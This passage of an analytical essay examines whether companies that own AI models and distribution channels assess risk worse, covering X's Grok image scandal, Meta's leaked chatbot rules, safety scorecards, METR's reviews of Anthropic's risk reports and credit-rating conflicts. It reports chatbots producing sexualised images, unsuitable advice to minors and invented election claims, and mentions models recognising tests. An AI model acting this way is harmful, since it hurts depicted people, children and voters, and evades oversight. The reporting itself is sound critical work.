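X may have thought that Grok, as a product of xAI, fell outside the assessment. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a related system. Article 34 would cover it in both cases. This is one scholar's reading and no court has tested it, but it would be odd if a platform could leave out of its assessment an account that constantly replies to users in public threads.

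### How child abuse material became a "low risk item"

X bases inherent risk on a harm's probability and severity, then adjusts it for the strength of its controls. "Managed" controls rank above "defined" ones. The 2025 report gives these results, among others:

| Risk on X | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
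| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence | High | Defined | Medium |

A one-step change in either of two grades would have raised X's residual risk rating for child abuse material from low to medium. This would have happened if X had graded its controls as "defined", which led to a medium rating for gender-based violence, or the inherent risk as critical, which led to one for hate speech.

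X relied on weak evidence to assess both the harm and its controls. It judged the scale of the harm to be moderate because users filed relatively few reports, though it conceded that user reports were an imperfect measure. People who look for abuse material don't want to report it. To control the risk, X relied heavily on matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but newly generated images have no fingerprint on file. X also scans for new material using methods that may work better, but it redacted the details.

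Another control was to suspend accounts that post abuse images. In the winter wave, @Grok itself posted many of the pictures. X's rules applied to AI-generated content "irrespective of the source", but a system designed to catch and ban hostile users has a gap when the company's own product posts the images.

X was more candid about gender-based violence. It admitted that it had "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity, meaning that it waited for complaints, and it lowered its grade for that reason. The edit button exposed this weakness a few months later. The admission doesn't appear to have led X to delay the button, so an honest entry in a risk report may not affect a launch.

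The audit for the year to June 2025 added little. X had replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, whose *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on ten provisions because the Commission was already investigating X under them. The ten included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. FTI had reached a conclusion under similar circumstances. BDO's overall opinion was negative only because it couldn't test those ten provisions, and it wrote that the result would otherwise have been "Positive with comments".

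X's next report changed less than one might expect after the wave of images. Scott and Jahangir found that in 2026 X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. By then X was under formal investigation over images made with its own tool. Its lawyers would have had good reason to avoid anything that sounded like an admission, which may explain the wording but also makes the report less useful to readers.

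### Did X assess Grok before launching it?

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January. Officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's features, including manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material. They are also examining whether X wrote and sent the Commission an ad hoc assessment of those features before deploying them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised".

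The European Commission's statement lists the ad hoc assessment among the duties it is checking. Press and legal summaries have described the assessment less carefully, in two ways that the statement does not support. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states as fact that X made no such assessment before it integrated Grok. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, describes it as a report that X will have to submit in future.

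Before the scandal, X wrote in its 2025 report that all products go through safety checks before deployment, and that it had "incorporated and followed" a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact. If X followed that process for Grok, it should have a dated document. If it decided that Grok was unlikely to have a critical impact, it should at least have a record of that decision.

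*The Commission Moves on Grok*, a lawyer's article for MediaLaws, argues that the case should turn on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that it plainly was, since non-consensual pornography is one of the best-known risks of image generators. The 2024 section on Taylor Swift strengthens this argument because it shows that X knew about the risk on its own network. An honest mistake therefore looks like the least likely of the three explanations given earlier for a bad assessment. The public evidence doesn't establish whether X failed to examine the risk or examined it and didn't disclose what it found.

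Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small might never have run the relevant test on a product with tens of millions of users. Vergnolle also links to a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, a better risk assessment would hardly have helped, since the company would have wanted the outcome the assessment was meant to prevent.

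The Commission also extended a 2023 case about X's recommendation system to include the effect of switching to recommendations based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The same family of models may therefore both make a picture and help decide who sees it. Neither EU law clearly requires a firm to test this combination.

The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission dealt with a missing assessment in 105 days. The slower pace could mean that X did produce a document and the dispute is about its quality. It could also reflect the US government pressure on European regulators that Vergnolle describes, or the complexity of the case. Quartz reported that the Commission had ordered X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

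Even if an ad hoc assessment exists, the public may not see it soon. When someone requested an earlier risk report by X, the Commission refused, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, disagreed and recommended that the Commission assess the report for release, but the Commission didn't do so. In Britain, a platform must complete a risk assessment but needn't send it to the regulator unless asked, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom opened its own investigation of X in January 2026 and, as of February, had issued the company no penalty for failing to complete a risk assessment.

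### X with somebody else's model

From August to December 2024, X ran an image generator that it didn't own. Grok made pictures with FLUX.1, a model from the independent German company Black Forest Labs. *The Verge* reported at the time that Grok would produce images of Taylor Swift in lingerie and Kamala Harris with a gun. xAI then replaced FLUX.1 with its own model, Aurora.

Buying its image model from another company didn't make X careful. The supplier, Black Forest Labs, could have insisted on stricter filters or withdrawn, but it was a new company with a very prominent customer. The Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024 are further evidence that common ownership isn't the only cause, because the image tool and the network belonged to unrelated companies and the abuse still reached millions of people.

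Shared ownership probably affected the scale. A separate developer would have had to accept responsibility for how a network it didn't control used its model before X could put an editing button on every picture and show the results in public replies. X and xAI had one controlling owner who wanted both to grow. Shared ownership also made it possible to restrict images on X while leaving them available in the Grok app. It seems to have mattered less for the risk reports. X could have omitted a supplier's model just as easily, and its existing habit of examining users' content rather than its own design would have led to the same omission.

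### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It contained rules on what Meta's chatbots could do, written for the staff and contractors who trained and tested them. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

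Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages about children, Meta removed them and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It also acknowledged enforcing its rules inconsistently. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of self-harm and eating disorders. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

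Meta had considered the risk and set a limit that it couldn't defend once outsiders saw it. Someone wrote the passages as examples of where that limit lay, and several departments signed off on them. The passages could still have been a mistake, since a 200-page document can contain bad examples that nobody reads closely.

Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on this. If the account is right, it is a fairly direct example of the pressure that common ownership can create, because the executive who controlled the apps and wanted people to spend time in them also oversaw the staff who set the model's limits.

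Europe's first risk reports could include little about AI that platforms had built themselves. Meta AI reached the EU only in March 2025, after Meta had written its 2023 and 2024 assessments, so there was no European service to assess. According to Scott and Jahangir, Meta wrote in its 2026 report on Facebook that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. A reader would need something like the current version of the leaked rules to know what that means for a conversation between a chatbot and a 14-year-old.

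In preliminary findings on scam advertisements in December 2026, the European Commission said that Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed scammers' repeated use of AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. Meta can contest these findings. Meta earns money from the advertisements even if the fakes were made with other companies' models, so a firm can have a reason to underrate the risks of AI it doesn't own.

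### Reviews by questionnaire

For years, Meta's staff had reviewed new features before launch for risks to privacy and to users. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

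Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. NPR also reported that decisions about products for EU users would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so the change may affect Europe less. That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automated controls could now do more of the work.

Automation could improve some reviews, because software applies rules consistently and isn't subject to social pressure from colleagues. But the software relies on the launching team's description of its own product, so a conflict of interest can affect the answers. In the picture-button example, suppose the form asks whether the feature "creates sexual content" and the team sincerely answers no, because it built the feature for holiday photographs. The automated review may then never cover the feature's use on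 strangers' pictures, which a human reviewer might have tested. Much also depends on who decides that a launch is low-risk.

Any large company could automate its reviews this way, whether or not it builds models. But a platform that bought a chatbot from another company would also have to follow that company's usage rules.

A platform that uses another company's model can also launch first and assess the risks properly later. In February 2023 Snapchat's owner, Snap, launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A *Washington Post* columnist posing as a 15-year-old soon got advice from it on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. In October 2023 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap hadn't adequately assessed the privacy risks to users, including children. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had revised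 its assessment. However, nothing published about My AI describes anything like written permission for romantic conversations with children.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has added AI to its search engine, a designated service, without a scandal on the scale of Grok's. AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, reached several EU countries in March 2025, and AI Mode followed that October. Scott and Jahangir found that Google's 2026 report included new risks concerning people who use AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and that Google noted growing signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

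Google used its risk report better than X did. Google named a risk, unhealthy attachment, that comes from how people use conversational products, including its own, whereas X mostly described content arriving from outside. But naming a risk is only the first stage of an assessment, and this one may be greatest in the Gemini app, which isn't a designated service.

The documented harm from AI Overviews has been more ordinary. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that some summaries gave misleading health information, such as advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food, which experts called the opposite of what patients need. Google defended the summaries' general quality but removed some of them. A search engine that bought its model could easily make the same mistakes, because they come from summarising web pages badly and showing the result to people who trust the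 results page. Ownership may have affected the speed of the rollout, since Google was using its own technology to defend Search against ChatGPT, but Microsoft was at least as hurried in its rollout of OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's Bing is the most useful comparison because it is a designated service whose generative AI feature is built largely on another company's models. In late 2023, the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing's chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates.

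In March 2024 the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six social platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Microsoft's reply didn't satisfy the Commission, which on 17 May sent the company a legally binding demand for internal documents and data about Copilot in Bing and the image tool Image Creator, due by 27 May. The Commission said it suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over risks such as invented answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft said it was cooperating. The demand was an early step and didn't establish a breach, but it shows that a regulator had the same difficulty getting information from a company that distributed a partner's model.

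Comparing these companies cannot isolate the effect of owning an AI model, because their histories also differ. X had cut its safety staff and quarrelled with regulators before it owned an AI model, while Google had spent two decades dealing with complaints about search results. The table lists the cases, and its last column gives a judgement on ownership.

| Feature | Launch | In risk reports or reviews | Rating or outcome | Harm later reported | Did owning the model matter? |
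|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | November 2023; edit button December 2025 | Not named in the published 2023–2025 reports; in 2026, AI images mostly treated as others' content | For X as a whole in 2025: child abuse material low, gender-based violence medium | Millions of sexualised images in under two weeks | Probably for the scale; less for the omission |
| Meta AI | United States 2023; EU March 2025 | Internal rules, leaked in 2025 | Romantic chat with children "acceptable", then withdrawn | Unsuitable conversations with minors | Plausibly, through pressure from the top |
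| Snapchat's My AI | February 2023 | UK regulator provisionally found the privacy assessment inadequate | Regulator closed the case after a revision | Unsuitable advice to a test user posing as a teenager | No, the model was OpenAI's |
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | EU March and October 2025 | Chatbot risks added in 2026 | No severity scale in the first two rounds | Misleading health answers | Probably little |
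| Copilot in Bing | February 2023, as Bing Chat | Commission demanded internal documents in May 2024 | Suspected breach | Errors about elections | No, the models were largely OpenAI's |

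## Do AI developers with more distribution report risk worse?

The platform reports all come from companies with large distribution channels, so they can't show whether a company without one would be more candid. Documents about AI models allow a better comparison because Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, writes them too. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, gives the test results for a particular model. Some companies now also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the combined risk from all their current models is acceptable.

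### Who keeps score

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, from outside testing to protection for whistleblowers. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded nine companies from 0 (a fail) to 4.3 (an A+). They relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and had to assume that official reports were true. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will therefore get a poor grade.

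SaferAI, another non-profit, scores only what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The median score was 18%, partly because the criteria hold a young industry to the standards of older ones. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would still score only 51%.

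The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how open they are about building and deploying models, so it bears less directly on risk. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, but selling to businesses doesn't always go with openness. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI wrote their own transparency reports for scoring, while the Stanford team had to prepare the ones for Anthropic and xAI. The index left out Microsoft.

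Some of the scorers have disclosed ties to the industry. SaferAI helped G42, an AI group from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that SaferAI then scored. One contributor to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

### Seven developers, then twelve

The table sets the two risk-related scorecards beside each developer's main channels.

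| Developer | Main channels | Safety index, overall (out of 4.3) | Safety index, risk assessment | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, Android, YouTube | 2.01 | C+ | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | X | 0.65 | D− | 16% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Windows, Office, Bing | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 24% |
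| Amazon | Shopping site, Alexa | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 22% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Anthropic | API, business tools | 2.66 | C+ | 34% | 49% |

At first sight, developers with more distribution do seem to report risk worse. The five developers whose owners already had a mass distribution channel score between 16% and 21% with SaferAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic score 33% and 34%. If distribution channels were unrelated to the scores, OpenAI and Anthropic would still take the top two of the seven places about 5% of the time (one in 21).

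That calculation treats OpenAI as a company without a distribution channel, but ChatGPT is one of the largest. If OpenAI counts as an integrated firm, the only remaining evidence is that Anthropic ranked first of seven, which would happen by chance one time in seven.

The pattern disappears when the comparison includes the other five companies that SaferAI scored: G42 (24%); the chipmaker Nvidia (16%); the coding start-up Magic (11%); Naver (10%), which runs a leading South Korean search engine; and Cohere (8%), which sells models to businesses much as Anthropic does. The seven companies with a mass channel, counting OpenAI and Naver, average 19.4%, compared with 18.6% for the five without one.

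The safety index gives a similar result. The five of its nine companies that I would class as integrated (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba) average 1.43. The other four, Anthropic and three developers without a comparable distribution channel (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral), average 1.09. Small companies have fewer people to write and carry out a framework, which probably lowers the second group's average. But if size matters that much, a fair comparison would include only the largest companies, and there are too few of them to draw a conclusion.

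SaferAI's governance scores give the suspicion more support. They cover who decides on a release, who may challenge the decision and who checks it afterwards, which is where a conflict of interest would have an effect. Google, Meta and xAI, the owners of the biggest search engine and social networks in the table, have the three lowest governance scores of the seven. The safety index's reviewers also couldn't tell which body at Google could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment and that xAI's names no one with authority to decide. However, Magic and Cohere score even lower than Google on governance, and OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group.

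Meta and xAI, which own social networks, do well on other points, and scored highest for working out in detail how a model might cause a catastrophe. Google and Meta both have enormous distribution, but they treated the risk of harmful manipulation in opposite ways. Google was the only company whose framework covered all four of the dangers SaferAI suggested, including manipulation, while Meta's testing left manipulation out, according to the safety index. This risk surely grows with reach, so Meta, whose apps reach billions of people, has more reason than most to study it.

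Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counted other safety work, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

### Why seven companies can't settle it

Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the other developers in more than how they distribute their models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. Both have long attracted staff who want to publish on safety. Google and Microsoft are much older companies with many other products. Meta spent years giving away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make a trained model work, and a company can't promise to withdraw a model once it has given away the weights. Musk controls both xAI and X, so a low score for xAI could reflect his attitude to safety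 rules as easily as xAI's distribution through X.

Separating these explanations would require two companies with similar size, leadership, purpose and release policy but very different distribution channels, and no such pair exists. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than to incentives shared across the industry. The wide spread of scores fits that explanation, but a company's priorities may depend on the distribution channels it owns.

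### Late cards and the EU code

The publication dates of risk reports are easier to compare than their quality. In late March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in a release it called experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told *TechCrunch* that the model wasn't at the frontier and didn't need one. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results. xAI published a model card in August.

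The delays at Google and xAI fit the idea that a company with its own distribution channel hurries to release models through it. GPT-4.1 fits less well. OpenAI launched it without a system card, but that launch was aimed at programmers and offered the model only through the API. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later.

xAI's framework had a more worrying history than its model card. A draft set specific capability levels at which the company would worry about a model, and the final version, which came out in August 2025, left them out. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the levels in the draft. The timing could be a coincidence, and the draft levels might have been badly chosen. But a company that removes a limit after its product has passed it ought to explain why.

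California law has since required large developers to publish a risk summary for new frontier models, which had been voluntary. The timing of outside testing remains a problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute's reviewers criticised this but also noted that no other company had explained how its outside tests related to internal use. OpenAI probably drew criticism for disclosing information that its rivals avoided giving.

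Signing the EU's Code of Practice is another sign of commitment. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

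Six of the seven accepted the chapter that matters most here, including four that belong to groups with a search engine, a social network or a huge retail business. Readers can infer little about a company's practice from its signature, since xAI signed this chapter and SaferAI ranks it last of the seven. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies across the industry fell short of the code's standard, particularly on independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

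### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has checked Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automating AI research was low, and expected the company to revise the public version. If distribution were the main cause of poor risk reporting, Anthropic's reports should withstand such reviews.

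Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends about sixty pages on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It lists its own weaknesses, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

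The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR's next finding concerned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI was contributing much to the research, plausibly because of AI. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and added that a higher figure seemed plausible, according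 to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. It matters because the policy has a threshold there, just as a one-step change in a grade decided whether X could call its risk from child abuse material low. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out a doubt the company had written down, which an assessment that reports what the firm knows would have included.

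METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

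Anthropic has no search engine or social network, so owning one can't explain any of this. The reviews also don't show that Anthropic reports worse than its rivals. Readers know about the gap between the two versions only because the company let METR read both. A developer that didn't share its private version would have no such gap on record. Google and Meta, which are larger firms, have also given METR access. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. xAI didn't take part.

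### Competition without a channel

A race between developers can produce the same temptation as a channel. In the earlier illustration, where delay cost 20% of the launch's value, testing paid for the separate developer once it expected to bear 7.5% of the harm. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and customers who switch won't come back. If delay now costs 60% of the launch's value, the threshold becomes

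(0.6 × 100 + 10) / 400 = 17.5%

where 100 is the value of the launch, 400 is the harm and 10 covers the test, as before. This is exactly the integrated firm's threshold. A strong rival can do as much to discourage testing as a social network that triples the value of the product.

Competition seems to explain the retreat from promises to pause better than distribution does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all said in some form that they would stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. According to the 2026 safety index, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges. If distribution were the main pressure, Anthropic should have held out longest, because it has the least distribution of the four. Instead, it replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements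 if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has started to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

These changes can be honest, since a company that no longer intends to pause alone is more candid if it says so than if it leaves in place a promise it would break. But when every company makes its standards depend on the others', each can loosen them in turn while still following its own policy.

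The effect of fundraising on risk reporting is harder to judge. A company that wants investors has a reason to make its models look both powerful and safe, and a launch is worth more to it before a share sale than after. But a public listing also makes vagueness legally risky, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. It warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and by 10 November it had amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That is much plainer than the August risk report. Some of the change may reflect three more months of progress, but lawyers' concern about shareholders probably contributed.

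Competition alone can't explain how well companies report risk, because companies that compete with each other have very different scores. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of distribution, because the companies are competing in large part for the users of search engines and chat apps.

### A better test

A stronger study would follow one company before and after it gained a mass distribution channel. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, because it was mainly a research laboratory and API seller until it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a 60-page system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. On that evidence, gaining a channel didn't make OpenAI publish less. But GPT-4 was also more capable, and the whole field was learning to write such documents.

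A comparison company can remove some of that general trend. If *O* is OpenAI's score for honest reporting and *A* is the score of a developer that gained no channel over the same period, the estimated effect of the channel is

(*O* after − *O* before) − (*A* after − *A* before)

The safety index allows a crude version of this comparison with Google in place of OpenAI. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google scored 1.76 and Anthropic 2.64. A year later, after Google had put conversational AI in front of Search users around the world, it scored 2.01 and Anthropic 2.66. Google gained 0.25 and Anthropic 0.02, so extra distribution went with an estimated improvement of 0.23. This is weak evidence, because Google already had an enormous distribution channel at the start, and the institute added indicators and a new reviewer in between. Still,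 the estimate is positive, whereas one would expect a negative estimate if distribution made reporting worse.

xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year, but it makes a poor experiment. Grok was already on X and Musk already controlled both companies, so their merger changed the ownership chart more than the channel. Its grade for risk assessment actually rose, from F to D−. The overall drop came from current harms, where reviewers cited the sexualised images, and from governance and information sharing.

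A proper study would need better scores than these. Raters could read the documents with company names removed, although a knowledgeable rater might still guess some of them. They could record how many days before or after launch each document appeared and compare its predictions with what users later managed to do. They could also score risks that grow with reach, such as manipulation or emotional dependence, separately from help with weapons. If owning a channel distorts assessment, documentation should get worse for models that a company puts into its mass products and stay about the same for models that it sells only through an API.

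The EU's AI Office is well placed to try this because it receives the signatories' model reports, including unpublished material. OpenAI's first DSA assessment will also let officials compare what OpenAI writes about ChatGPT as a mass service with what it wrote about the same models when it released them.

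## What happens when the seller makes or pays for the risk estimate?

The AI industry is too young and has too few large companies to show how much a financial stake biases risk assessments. Finance has a much longer record. Borrowers began paying for their own credit ratings in the early 1970s, and since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks estimate the risk of their own trades and, later, of their own loans. Each loan either defaults or gets repaid, so researchers can compare the estimates with what happened and measure the bias.

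### When borrowers began to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), use a scale of about twenty steps, or notches, with AAA at the top. The ten highest notches, down to BBB−, count as investment grade. Many insurers, banks and funds face rules that penalise them for holding lower-rated debt, so a borrower near the cutoff may care a great deal about one notch.

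Investors originally paid for bond ratings, which they bought in printed manuals. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the manuals. Under this "issuer-pays" arrangement, the company whose debt may look risky is also the rating agency's customer and can switch to another agency.

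Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were likely to earn S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most reason to please the issuer.

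Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also show it more private information, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, an American agency that investors pay, and found that neither arrangement reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P did better than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, the third-largest agency, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but attributes S&P's errors to a lack of skill.

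The effect of money is easier to see when the same client has more at stake in some rating decisions than in others. Some loan contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility that Walt Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost about $225,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) used hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of such loans to compare downgrades that cost the client money with downgrades that did not. When the cost of a downgrade rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or 26% of its average level.

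The median cost was about $520,000 a year, which is small for companies of this size. Borrowers with more at stake might also have been better at hiding bad news, so Herpfer and Maturana looked at a collapse in commodity prices that no oil or mining company could have hidden. The agencies were still reluctant to make costly downgrades. Moody's and S&P both promised to protect the quality of their ratings when they settled with the US government over their role in the 2008 financial crisis, but Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement afterwards.

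A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or bonds and divides the pool into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are poor. A credit rating agency's computer model calculated how large the AAA slice could be, and the agency's staff could then adjust the result. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than the model's result. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the biggest increases, and those with bigger increases later suffered more severe downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that more than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis hit securities that had been rated AAA.

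*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) examined mortgage securities from 2004 to 2006, at the height of the boom. Buyers demanded higher interest on securities from large issuers, which brought the rating agencies the most business, than on similar securities from small issuers. Prices of the large issuers' securities later fell more than those of the small issuers. Buyers had therefore allowed for some favouritism in the ratings, but apparently too little.

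Adding another credit rating agency can make ratings worse or better, depending on who pays it. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, competing for the same issuers' fees, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were less closely related to market interest rates and worse at predicting default. Xia (2014), who studied whether an agency paid by investors can improve the ratings of agencies paid by issuers, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering it. Investors paid Egan-Jones, so it had no issuer to please, and S&P could expect to be embarrassed if Egan-Jones spotted a problem first.

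Investors can want flattering ratings too. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and they increasingly use private ratings that only the paying investor and the regulator see. Their holdings of bonds with such ratings reached $478 billion in 2025. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that insurers facing the largest increases in capital requirements turned to private ratings most. It also found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated ones, by a margin equivalent to one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. The Royal Gazette reports that a Columbia University study found privately rated debt about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade. The rating agency KBRA disputes that study's methods and its reading of the evidence in *Private Credit*. If the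 studies are right, changing who pays for a rating helps only when the new payer wants it to be accurate.

### A rater and a borrower with the same owner

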